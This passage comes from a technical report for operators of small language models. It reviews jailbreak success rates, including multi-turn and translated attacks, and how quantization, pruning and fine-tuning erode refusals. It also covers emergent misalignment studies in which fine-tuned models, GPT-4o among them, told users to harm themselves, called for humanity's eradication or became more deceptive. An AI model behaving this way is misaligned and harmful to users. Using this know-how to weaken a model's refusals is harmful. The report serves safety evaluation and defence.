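The clearest results come from comparing versions of the same model. Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. MiniCPM-2B gave harmful answers to 18.6% of plain requests after supervised fine-tuning alone and 45.7% after DPO, and its average rate of harmful answers over the 12 methods rose from 41.7% to 60.5%. For two 1.8-billion-parameter models from the company H2O, the average rose by 9 percentage points for one and 7 for the other, although one did no worse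 on plain requests.

Replies from the DPO versions often began as refusals and then complied. The researchers suggest that preference data made up mostly of ordinary requests rewards helpful replies and makes the words of a refusal less likely. That is plausible, but DPO doesn't always weaken refusals. Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 also went through a DPO stage and are among the most resistant models in the study, so the content of the preference examples probably matters more than the method.

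Distillation shows the same pattern. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 28.9% over the 12 methods. Two other 1.5-billion-parameter models, distilled from the same teacher family with training examples that included reasoning about safety, averaged 6.7% and 1.6%. Yi and colleagues found that distillation also made a larger model less safe. Llama 3 8B gave the harmful answer to 5.9% of plain requests, compared with 47.4% for the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

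These low rates should be checked against the number of needless refusals, which the CCS paper did not count. It scored replies for harm, variety and fluency, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

Retraining against attacks also helps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three of their weakest models on examples from one attack method, and the average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%. But the success rate of attacks in multi-turn conversations hardly changed.

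### Twelve models from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters

A correlation across models of up to 5 billion parameters can't show whether a small model is less safe than a very large one. A hackathon preprint by Pal covers a much wider range of sizes. Pal sent each of twelve models 400 harmful requests twice, once plain and once inside published wrappers. A classifier labelled the replies, and one person rechecked about a tenth of them.

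| Model | Parameters | Plain (%) | Wrapped (%) | Log-odds shift | Confused replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 2.90 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 2.39 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 2.06 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 2.30 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 2.28 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.79 | 2.1 |
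| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | 16.8 | 65.2 | 2.23 | 21.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8 | 25.4 | 1.91 | 9.2 |

In both model families with several sizes, attack success falls steeply as model size increases. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, had a wrapped attack success rate of 12.0%.

Wrapping seems to hurt small models far more, adding 59 points for the smallest Qwen and 11 for the largest. Much of that difference comes from the percentage scale, since a model that starts near zero has little room to show a large change in points. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the shift is the difference between the logarithms of the odds after and before wrapping. For Qwen2.5-0.5B:

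$$\ln\frac{0.708}{0.292} - \ln\frac{0.118}{0.882} = 0.89 - (-2.01) = 2.90$$

The odds rose about eighteenfold, from 0.13 to 2.42. For Qwen2.5-72B they rose about eightfold, a log-odds shift of 2.06. The shifts for all twelve models fall between 1.7 and 2.9. Small models have a slightly larger average shift, but the difference nearly disappears if the classifier wrongly flags even 1% of safe replies. The reliable finding is therefore a shift of roughly two to three at every size.

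This gives operators a rough way to interpret a vendor's figures. If a model gives the harmful answer to 5% of plain requests, a shift in this range implies that it does so for 23% to 49% of wrapped ones. Plain tests ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order as wrapped tests (rank correlation 0.96), but greatly understated how often the models gave harmful answers to wrapped requests.

The last column gives the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, which was 31.1% for the smallest Qwen. The classifier must have counted some of these confused replies as successful attacks too, since that model's attack success rate was 70.8% and the two figures add up to more than 100%. Even with every confused reply subtracted, the attack success rate averaged about 40% for the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini and about 16% for the large ones.

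Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, is an exception to this pattern. Its wrapped rate was less than half that of Llama-3.2-3B and half that of a Qwen model nearly twice its size. This lead appears to hold after confused replies are subtracted, which leaves Phi-3.5-mini at 16.2%, Llama-3.2-3B at 36.4% and Gemma-2-2B at 43.6%. Pal nevertheless calls it the least stable result in the preprint because it depends on how those replies are scored. A better reason to doubt the lead is that Phi-3.5-mini was the only local model that always picked the most likely token, while the Qwen and Llama models sampled at random.

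### Long conversations

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested eight open-weight models, using automated attacks and a judge model to score the replies. A 1-billion-parameter model did best, although most of the others were many times larger. The average attack success rate was 13.1% for single messages and 64.2% for multi-turn conversations.

Google's Gemma 3 1B, the only small model of the eight, had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate at 25.9%, compared with 86.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 87.0% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On single messages, Gemma's rate was 15.3%, and four of the other seven models did better.

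Cisco's researchers attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety, which they infer from the developers' technical reports. Gemma could also have lost track of the conversation. The researchers count a failure when a model produces harmful content, reveals protected information or bypasses its restrictions, so an irrelevant reply would presumably pass. They did not distinguish between the two explanations. Cisco also sells the kind of security product that its report recommends, and it warns that its judge may have mislabelled some replies.

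Large commercial models have the same weakness. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in Cisco's follow-up on 15 proprietary models, multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, against 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn rate for one of the 15, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. If small models gain as much from reasoning, a phone app that switches it off also gives up some safety, but Cisco's result for one large model can't establish that they do.

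### Size or training

The evidence that larger models refuse more harmful requests is strongest when the models differ greatly in size. The share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 answers falls from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 12.6% at 72 billion. StableLM 2 answered 75.7% of plain harmful requests at 1.6 billion parameters and 18.6% at 12 billion. Yi and colleagues compared 13 small models with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found a slight link between size and safety on plain requests and a stronger one under jailbreaks.

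Models of similar size differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Among models of 1 to 2 billion parameters in the CCS paper, average attack success ran from 1.6% to 68.0%. Within a family, larger models are not reliably safer. In Yi and colleagues' results, as Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, attack success fell from 7.9% to 0.8% on plain requests, but the average under jailbreaks rose from 34.3% to 50.4%. Llama 3.2 1B was the most resistant to jailbreaks of all 16 models, at 7.4%. Pal also cites HarmBench, an earlier benchmark that found no effect of size within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

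Three of these studies tested some of the same models with plain requests, and the rates differ by up to fourteen times:

| Plain requests answered harmfully (%) | Yi and colleagues | Pal | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0 | 16.0 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7 | 10.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.9 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 4.8 | 20.0 |

Pal finds the 3B Llama model safer than the 1B, but the other two studies show the reverse. Part of the reason is probably that the studies use different questions. Wang and colleagues include requests for legal, financial and health advice, which a developer may consider acceptable for a model to answer. An operator can compare models within one study, but comparing rates across studies is close to meaningless.

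The gap Pal found between small and large models may have causes other than size. The small models ran locally with weights stored in 4 bits, while the large ones ran on hosted services that may add their own filters. The models also sampled their tokens differently. The Llama family mixes two generations, and vendors may put more effort into refusal training for their larger models. The classifier was also less reliable on weak models, since its agreement with the human checker fell almost in step with rising attack success. The section on test results discusses how far an operator can correct for such errors.

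Sampling may matter a lot. Wang and colleagues always took the most likely token, and one of their methods used wrappers from a public collection that Pal also drew on. Phi-3.5-mini took the most likely token in both studies, and its rates with wrappers were close, at 28.0% and 25.4%. Llama 3.2 1B sampled at random in Pal's study, and its rates were 7.4% and 65.6%. Two models are far too few to prove that sampling matters, and the studies also used different number formats and classifiers.

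Pal says it would help to run the same model both locally at 4 bits and on a hosted service. Another part of the preprint comes close to this. To test whether a user's location affects refusals, Pal sent wrapped requests through five cities to Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on a hosted service. Averaged over the cities, the rates were 47.6% for Qwen and 30.4% for Phi, compared with 51.2% and 25.4% in the local runs. The mix of wrappers was different, so this is only a rough control, but it suggests that hosting explains little of the gap between Qwen's 7B and 72B models.

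Separating the effects of size and training would take a larger experiment. A developer would train one family of models at several sizes on the same text and refusal examples, then train extra copies at a single size with more or fewer refusal examples. All the models would run in the same number format with the same sampling, and people would check a sample of the labels for each one. Outside researchers can't do this with finished weights, which is why Wang and colleagues describe their factor analysis as largely observational.

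Without a direct test, the most reasonable reading is that size and training both affect how well a model refuses harmful requests, but over different ranges of model size. Moving from a 1-billion-parameter model to a very large hosted one probably improves refusals, at least against published jailbreak wrappers. Among models that fit on a phone or laptop, how the developer trained the model is a better guide to its refusals than its parameter count.

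### Requests in other languages

Most examples used to train models to refuse are in English, and a model may not apply that training to other languages. Digital Trends, citing a report by the news site Rest of World, says safeguards that catch harmful requests in English may be less effective or easier to bypass in other languages, but it gives no rates.

One attack tested by Yi and colleagues translates harmful questions into several languages. Phi-3.5-mini gave harmful answers to 1.4% of plain English requests and 26.0% of translated ones, and Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 0.8% to 21.1%. TinyLlama's rate fell from 63.8% to 20.0%, but this doesn't indicate better safety, because its replies were often meaningless phrases unrelated to the question. The English and translated question sets may not match exactly, so these changes are approximate.

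Wang and colleagues translated their 70 questions into six languages. Chinese and Italian have plenty of training text, Arabic and Korean a moderate amount, and Bengali and Swahili little. Models built for many languages, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2, gave relatively more harmful answers in Arabic and Korean. Models that officially support only English were easier to attack in Chinese or Italian than in Swahili, probably because they had picked up some Chinese and Italian from web pages in their training text. The researchers attributed the low rates of harmful answers in Swahili to models that can't write coherent Swahili.

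A small model is most dangerous in languages it handles well enough to be useful but in which it was trained on few refusals. More languages will fall into that group as small models improve, unless vendors add refusal examples at the same pace.

An operator that tests only in English is unlikely to notice if a model refuses fewer harmful requests in other languages. Users seldom report harmful answers they asked for, and the English tests will keep showing a low rate of harmful answers. To find the problem, the operator needs harmful test requests in each language it sells in, and someone who reads that language to check the judge model's labels.

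## How quantization, pruning and fine-tuning change a model's safety

Compression and fine-tuning both change the weights that a model's refusals depend on, and operators' quality tests may not show the damage.

### How compression changes the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse scale. Four bits can encode 16 values, and a common scheme uses them for zero, seven positive levels and up to eight negative ones. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70. Dividing it by seven gives a step of 0.10, and the software rounds every weight in the group to a multiple of that step. A weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3, and one of 0.04 becomes 0. In general, for a weight $x$ and a step $s$:

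$$Q(x) = s \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)$$

Rounding changes each weight in this group by at most half a step, or 0.05. But the step depends on the largest weight, so one outlier can increase the rounding error across the whole group. If the largest weight were 2.10, the step would be 0.30 and a weight of 0.14 would also become 0. At 8 bits there are 127 positive levels, so the original group would have a step of about 0.0055, and the weight of 0.04 would become 0.039.

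Most compressed small models come in one of three forms. GGUF, the file format of the llama.cpp runtime, stores weights in small blocks, each with its own rounding step, at levels from Q8_0 (8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (roughly 2 bits). AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most to the output and rescales them before rounding so they lose less precision. GPTQ also uses sample text, but it rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error.

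Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the ones closest to zero because they usually contribute least to the output. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is risky because refusals may depend on small weights that ordinary tasks hardly use. Magnitude pruning can delete these weights because it ranks weights only by size.

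### Why quality scores can miss lost refusals

Suppose a model receives a harmful request, and the two most likely first words of its reply are "I", which would begin a refusal, and "Sure". If the raw score for "I" is 0.2 higher, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and a model that always picks the most likely token refuses. If rounding errors from quantization shift the difference by 0.3 toward "Sure", then "Sure" leads by 52.5% to 47.5% and the model complies. The same error would not change the answer to "The capital of France is", where the right word might lead by 8.

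A quality score barely changes because it averages over many tokens, most of which are like the France example. But the model can start answering any harmful request that it previously refused only narrowly. Small models probably have more of these narrow refusals. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Pal examined, for instance, the internal activations for refused and answered requests were close together.

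Quantization software also does nothing specific to protect refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues point out in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) that standard methods minimize the difference between a model's outputs before and after rounding. The software usually measures that difference on a small sample of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia passages, which contains few if any requests that a model should refuse.

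### An audit of 51 models and formats

The most direct test of whether quality scores can replace safety tests is a June 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026). It compares 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Six of the combinations are baselines and the other 45 are compressed versions. Eleven of the compressed versions use AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, and the other 34 are GGUF files at various quantization levels.

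Each version received 735 prompts to test quality and 468 to test safety, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions about truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar calls a version a hidden-danger case if its quality score rises or drops by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. A version with the same loss of refusals whose quality drops by up to 5 points is a near-hidden case. The quality score here is BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a reply's meaning with that of a reference answer.

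| Model | Format | Quality change (points) | Refusal change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
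| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Nine versions met the rule, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, while its quality score rose. An operator who ran safety tests only on files with suspicious quality results would have approved both. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B would have been easier to catch, because their quality collapsed along with their safety.

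The GGUF files did much better. None of the 22 versions compressed to 4 bits or more was a hidden-danger case, and no refusal rate at those levels moved by more than 2.7 points, according to the judge model's labels. Kadadekar's fuller set of checks still rejected one Q4_K_M file. The preprint treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level that held up across all six models, but recommends safety tests there too.

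The hidden-danger rule sets no limit on how much quality may rise, and a gain of 8 points means that the replies changed a lot. If the rule required quality to stay within 2 points in either direction, five of the nine cases would remain, all of them Llama 3.2 or Mistral. The looser rule suits its purpose, since no operator rejects a file for scoring too well, but in the most dramatic cases the model's other behavior changed too.

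The sizes of the losses are also uncertain. The refusal changes in the table are all multiples of 1/220, so they probably come from 220 prompts, which would make the smallest loss 25 replies. They also appear to have been measured by matching refusal phrases in the text. When the judge model labeled whole replies, the losses were at most 56.8 points for any AWQ file and 51.4 for any GPTQ file, which is still very large. No person checked the labels, but Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category.

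Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure. In all 36 pairings, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. This rules out a reliable link between quality and safety, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two were unrelated, six models would show a mix of directions 97% of the time ($1 - 2 \times 0.5^6$). Kadadekar rightly puts more weight on the list of hidden-danger cases.

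Measurements of the models' internals did not explain which versions lost their refusals. In the AWQ and GPTQ versions, the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of versions that kept their refusals. The direction in the activations that separates refusal from compliance was also almost unchanged in every version.

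### A screen based on how refusals begin

A model with solid refusal training tends to decline with the same few phrases. Kadadekar noticed that versions that had lost refusals also varied their wording more in the refusals that remained, and turned this into a screen called the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI). It compares the compressed model with its baseline on four features:

1. the share of refusals that use the most common opening;
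2. the share of refusal openings that are unique;
3. how evenly the refusals spread across different openings;
4. the average length of a refusal.

For each feature, the size of the change, scaled from 0 to 1 across all the files in the audit, gives a value $\phi_i$. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that tracked lost refusals more closely in the audit:

$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

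A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share of unique openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

The screen flagged all ten hidden and near-hidden cases and put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in the low-risk group. With a low-risk group of similar size, the best single feature flagged nine of the ten cases, and the change in refusal rate alone flagged eight. Because there were only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the screen's detection rate has a lower bound of 72%.

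The screen will probably perform worse in other tests, because Kadadekar chose its features, weights and cut-offs using the same 45 versions it was tested on. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out one version at a time and refitted the weights, but that check kept the features and cut-offs chosen from all 45. All the models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all the prompts were single messages in English. Kadadekar says operators should recalibrate the screen before using it on other models.

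Screening with the score also saves little work compared with a direct safety test. An operator must still send harmful requests to both versions and collect the refusals, and avoids only the labelling. The screen seems most useful for an operator who has dozens of compressed files to compare and no reliable judge model.

### Studies that found smaller changes

Li and colleagues tested six models in an October 2026 article on compressing models for edge devices. They sent each model 100 harmful prompts at full precision, at 8 and 4 bits, and after pruning 10% or 20% of the weights. They concluded that compression harms models under 4 billion parameters most, citing Llama-3.2-1B. At 4 bits, 21 of its 100 replies switched between refusing and complying.

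That figure counts switches in both directions. The model went from refusing to answering on only five of the 21 harmful requests, so it must have answered the other 16 at full precision and refused them after compression. The table shows the same subtraction for all six models.

| Model | Lost at 4 bits | Gained at 4 bits | Lost after 20% pruning | Gained after 20% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
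| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Across the six models, 4-bit rounding removed 34 refusals and added 46. Pruning 20% of the weights removed 44 and added 40. Compression changed which harmful requests the models refused but hardly changed how many. This fits the idea that the prompts that flip are mostly ones on which the model was almost equally likely to refuse or comply, so rounding can change the result in either direction.

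The evidence that model size matters is also weak. At 4 bits, the three models under 4 billion parameters lost 6.3 refusals on average, and the three larger ones lost 5.0. The smaller Gemma-2-2B was among the most stable models, while the larger Mistral-7B was among the least stable. Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contained a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous". A reply that gives harmful instructions with a warning would count as a refusal, so some flips between refusal and compliance may be only changes in wording.

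*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), a July preprint, found even less change. The study used 313 forbidden requests and a grader trained to recognize harmful content. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the requests, compared with 20.4% at 16 bits, and its refusal rate rose from 38.3% to 40.3%. Refusals also rose slightly in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and stayed almost the same in Gemma 2 9B. Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed in any of the four models. The preprint also cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

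They did find one worrying sign inside the models. Their method measures which words a model is close to producing just before it replies, and checks whether words about danger and refusal are more common after harmful requests than after harmless ones that sound alarming. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the AUROC for separating the two kinds of request from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, while the larger models' scores changed by less than 0.01. In the 4B and 8B Qwen models, though, words associated with complying became relatively more common after harmful requests. This shift didn't lead to more harmful answers to the plain requests in this test, but it might under a jailbreak.

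### What may explain the conflict

The number of bits can't explain the difference, because Kadadekar's worst results and the other two studies' mild results all come from 4-bit models. The Q4_K_M files in Kadadekar's audit are also 4-bit, and their refusal rates barely changed. Model size doesn't explain it either, since Llama-3.2-1B lost more than 60 points in one study and gained 11 refusals per 100 prompts in another.

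The rounding method is a more likely explanation. Li's and Prosvirnin's teams both used NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no sample text. AWQ and GPTQ rounding is based on sample text, and if that text contains no harmful requests, these methods may preserve ordinary writing at the expense of refusals. The software may matter as well. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and made the AWQ and GPTQ files with two others, and a difference in how these programs apply the chat template could by itself eliminate many refusals. Nobody has yet run the same model through all these formats with the same template, prompts and judge.

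For now, a sensible operator would treat a GGUF file at 4 bits or more, or an NF4 model, as likely to refuse about as often as the original, and an AWQ or GPTQ file as unknown until tested. Kadadekar's 11 files are too few to judge either method unsafe in general, especially as one person made them all. But the losses were large enough that it would be careless to assume an untested file still refuses reliably. Kadadekar also cites work showing that a model file can be tampered with so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

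### Rounding methods that protect refusals

Wee and colleagues changed what the quantization software optimizes. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), uses two reference models: the finished model with its instruction and safety training, and the base model from before that training. While choosing how to transform the weights before rounding, the software minimizes this quantity:

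$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}_{\text{top}} - \alpha \cdot \text{KL}_{\text{diff}}$$

Both terms measure how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities are from a reference. The first compares them with the finished model's probabilities on the finished model's 500 most likely tokens. The second compares them with the base model's probabilities on the 500 tokens where the two references differ most. Subtracting the second term rewards distance from the base model, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this reward, working best at 0.75. The method needs no harmful examples, and it took about 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 minutes for the method it builds on.

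The researchers rounded both the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) to 4 bits, which is harsher than the formats in the audit. They scored safety with SafetyBench, which tests whether a model picks the safe answer to a question.

| SafetyBench accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 16 bits | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| Base model, 16 bits | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
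| GPTQ, 4 bits | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant, 4 bits | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| CAQ, 4 bits | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

CAQ kept nearly all of the finished models' accuracy on SafetyBench. The comparison with GPTQ exaggerates its benefit, because all three GPTQ models scored about 36%, which suggests guessing. Their general abilities collapsed too, so any quality test would have caught the damage. OSTQuant, the method CAQ builds on, is a fairer comparison, and CAQ's gain over it is 2.6 points for Llama 3.1 and less than one point for the other two models. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognizes safe behaviour, and a model can do that well and still comply with harmful requests.

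Quantization can also restore refusals that a model lost during fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) first trains a simple classifier for each layer of the original model to separate the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. Then, while rounding the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, it keeps the activations for harmless inputs as close as possible to their previous values and pushes those for harmful inputs back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. This takes under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one high-end gaming graphics card.

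In the Q-realign experiments, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 40.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset in which 5% of the examples were malicious. After Q-realign was applied, the figure was 7.9%, and accuracy on the downstream test fell from 48.0% to 47.2%. The main comparison leaves the rival methods unquantized, so it can't show how a fine-tuned model would behave after ordinary 8-bit rounding. The experiments also covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the internal separation in a 1-billion-parameter model is strong enough for the method to work.

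### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Harmless training examples can weaken refusals because they reward only helpful replies, the same explanation Wang and colleagues suggested for preference training. A dataset for sorting support tickets or answering questions about boilers may contain thousands of helpful replies and no refusals, so nothing in it keeps the weights that produced refusals from changing.

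Tan and colleagues traced this drift through the layers of Llama-2-7B. They decoded the activations at each layer directly into text, skipping the layers above. In the original model, activations from about layer 20 upwards produced refusals for nearly all harmful requests. After fine-tuning with a larger share of malicious examples, fewer than 20% of these requests produced a refusal even at layer 30, and the activations for harmful and harmless requests had moved closer together.

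It is less clear how much damage purely harmless data does. With no malicious examples in the dataset, the same model gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of requests. Llama 2 was already cautious, so a model with weaker refusals might lose more. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment by Rim and colleagues in which benign fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51%. Schreiber and Goldstein also found some loss of alignment in models they trained only on secure code.

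A small share of malicious examples in the training data can greatly increase harmful answers. When Tan and colleagues raised the malicious share of their dataset from zero to 5%, harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 40.4%. Raising it to 20% added only another 10.6 points. Sharma and Mehta advise operators to collect 10,000 to 50,000 past interactions for an adapter, and 5% of that would be 500 to 2,500 records. Few operators would collect that many openly malicious records by accident, but an app that logs whatever its users ask and keeps the replies that satisfied them could gather some.

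### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the study's controls. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material.

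Researchers measure the effect by asking a fine-tuned model open questions outside the training subject and having a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. A typical test collects 50 answers to each of eight questions. A small training set is enough to cause misalignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful datasets of 1,247 medical, 1,156 financial and 1,089 sports examples. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers on other subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

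One explanation for this breadth is that a general tendency to harm may be easier to learn than a narrow one. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both the bad advice and to limit it to that subject. *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on a similar internal representation of misalignment, which fits the training data better and more stably than a change confined to one subject.

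*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) produced emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Later comparisons across model sizes start at about 4 billion parameters and have conflicting results on whether size matters.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two, both above 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in each of two training runs. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the insecure and secure versions were almost the same. But training on reckless medical advice instead made all 12 models misaligned. Larger models still changed more, and the correlation with size was stronger than for code (0.90 against 0.67).

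Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous content, on 3,202 prompts. They excluded prompts on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the rise in misbehaviour as a share of the room left for it to rise:

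$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model that goes from misbehaving 10% of the time to 28%, for example, has a $\Delta$ of 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, $\Delta$ was 0.217 for Gemma 3 at 4 billion parameters and 0.220 at 12 billion, and 0.236 for Qwen3 at 8 billion and 0.197 at 32 billion. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, had the highest average, 0.565, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, had the second-lowest, 0.079. A model's vendor and release date again seem more informative to an operator than its size.

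The average obscures large differences between behaviors. In Gemma 3 4B, the score was 0.583 for deception but 0.005 for flattery and 0.024 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An operator who tested only for weapons advice would conclude that nothing had changed. Some of the change reflects general damage to the model, which also lost 5.9 points on tests of ability. Each result comes from a single training run, which is a weakness because in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three of the 12 models became misaligned in one run but not the other.

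The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Insecure code had little effect on small models in the first study and was one of the less harmful datasets in the second, while bad advice harmed models of every size in both. For operators of small models, bad advice in fine-tuning data is therefore a bigger danger than insecure code.

### Preventing and limiting the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein's main remedy is to stop training early. They saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they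 cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping did much worse with medical advice, the kind of data to which small models are most vulnerable. Misalignment appeared on average 39% of the way through training, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of task performance. The task was giving reckless advice, which an operator wouldn't want to keep. In practice, the bad examples would be a minority in a useful dataset, and the study didn't test whether early stopping helps in that situation.

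Checking the answers in the training data looks more promising. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as 12 of their bad datasets, but with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. The subject matter was harmless in itself, so operators need to read the answers, or at least a sample of them.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to misbehave only when asked. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but that targeted prompts could bring much of the misalignment back. The method would suit an operator who needs a model to produce bad examples on purpose, such as fake phishing emails for staff training.

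Fine-tuning can make a model less truthful without causing broad misbehaviour, so testing only for broad misbehaviour would miss the change. Schreiber and Goldstein's 8-billion-parameter Llama models showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but they became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base version became less truthful in both training runs. Stopping training at step 31 of 40 in one run and step 20 in the other prevented this decline, and by then the models had learned the whole coding task.

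## Loops, broken formats and drifting answers

A model that keeps its knowledge and its refusals through compression and fine-tuning can still fail to give a usable answer. It may repeat one sentence until it reaches its output limit, give the right answer in a format the app can't read, or start well and then go wrong.

### How a model gets stuck

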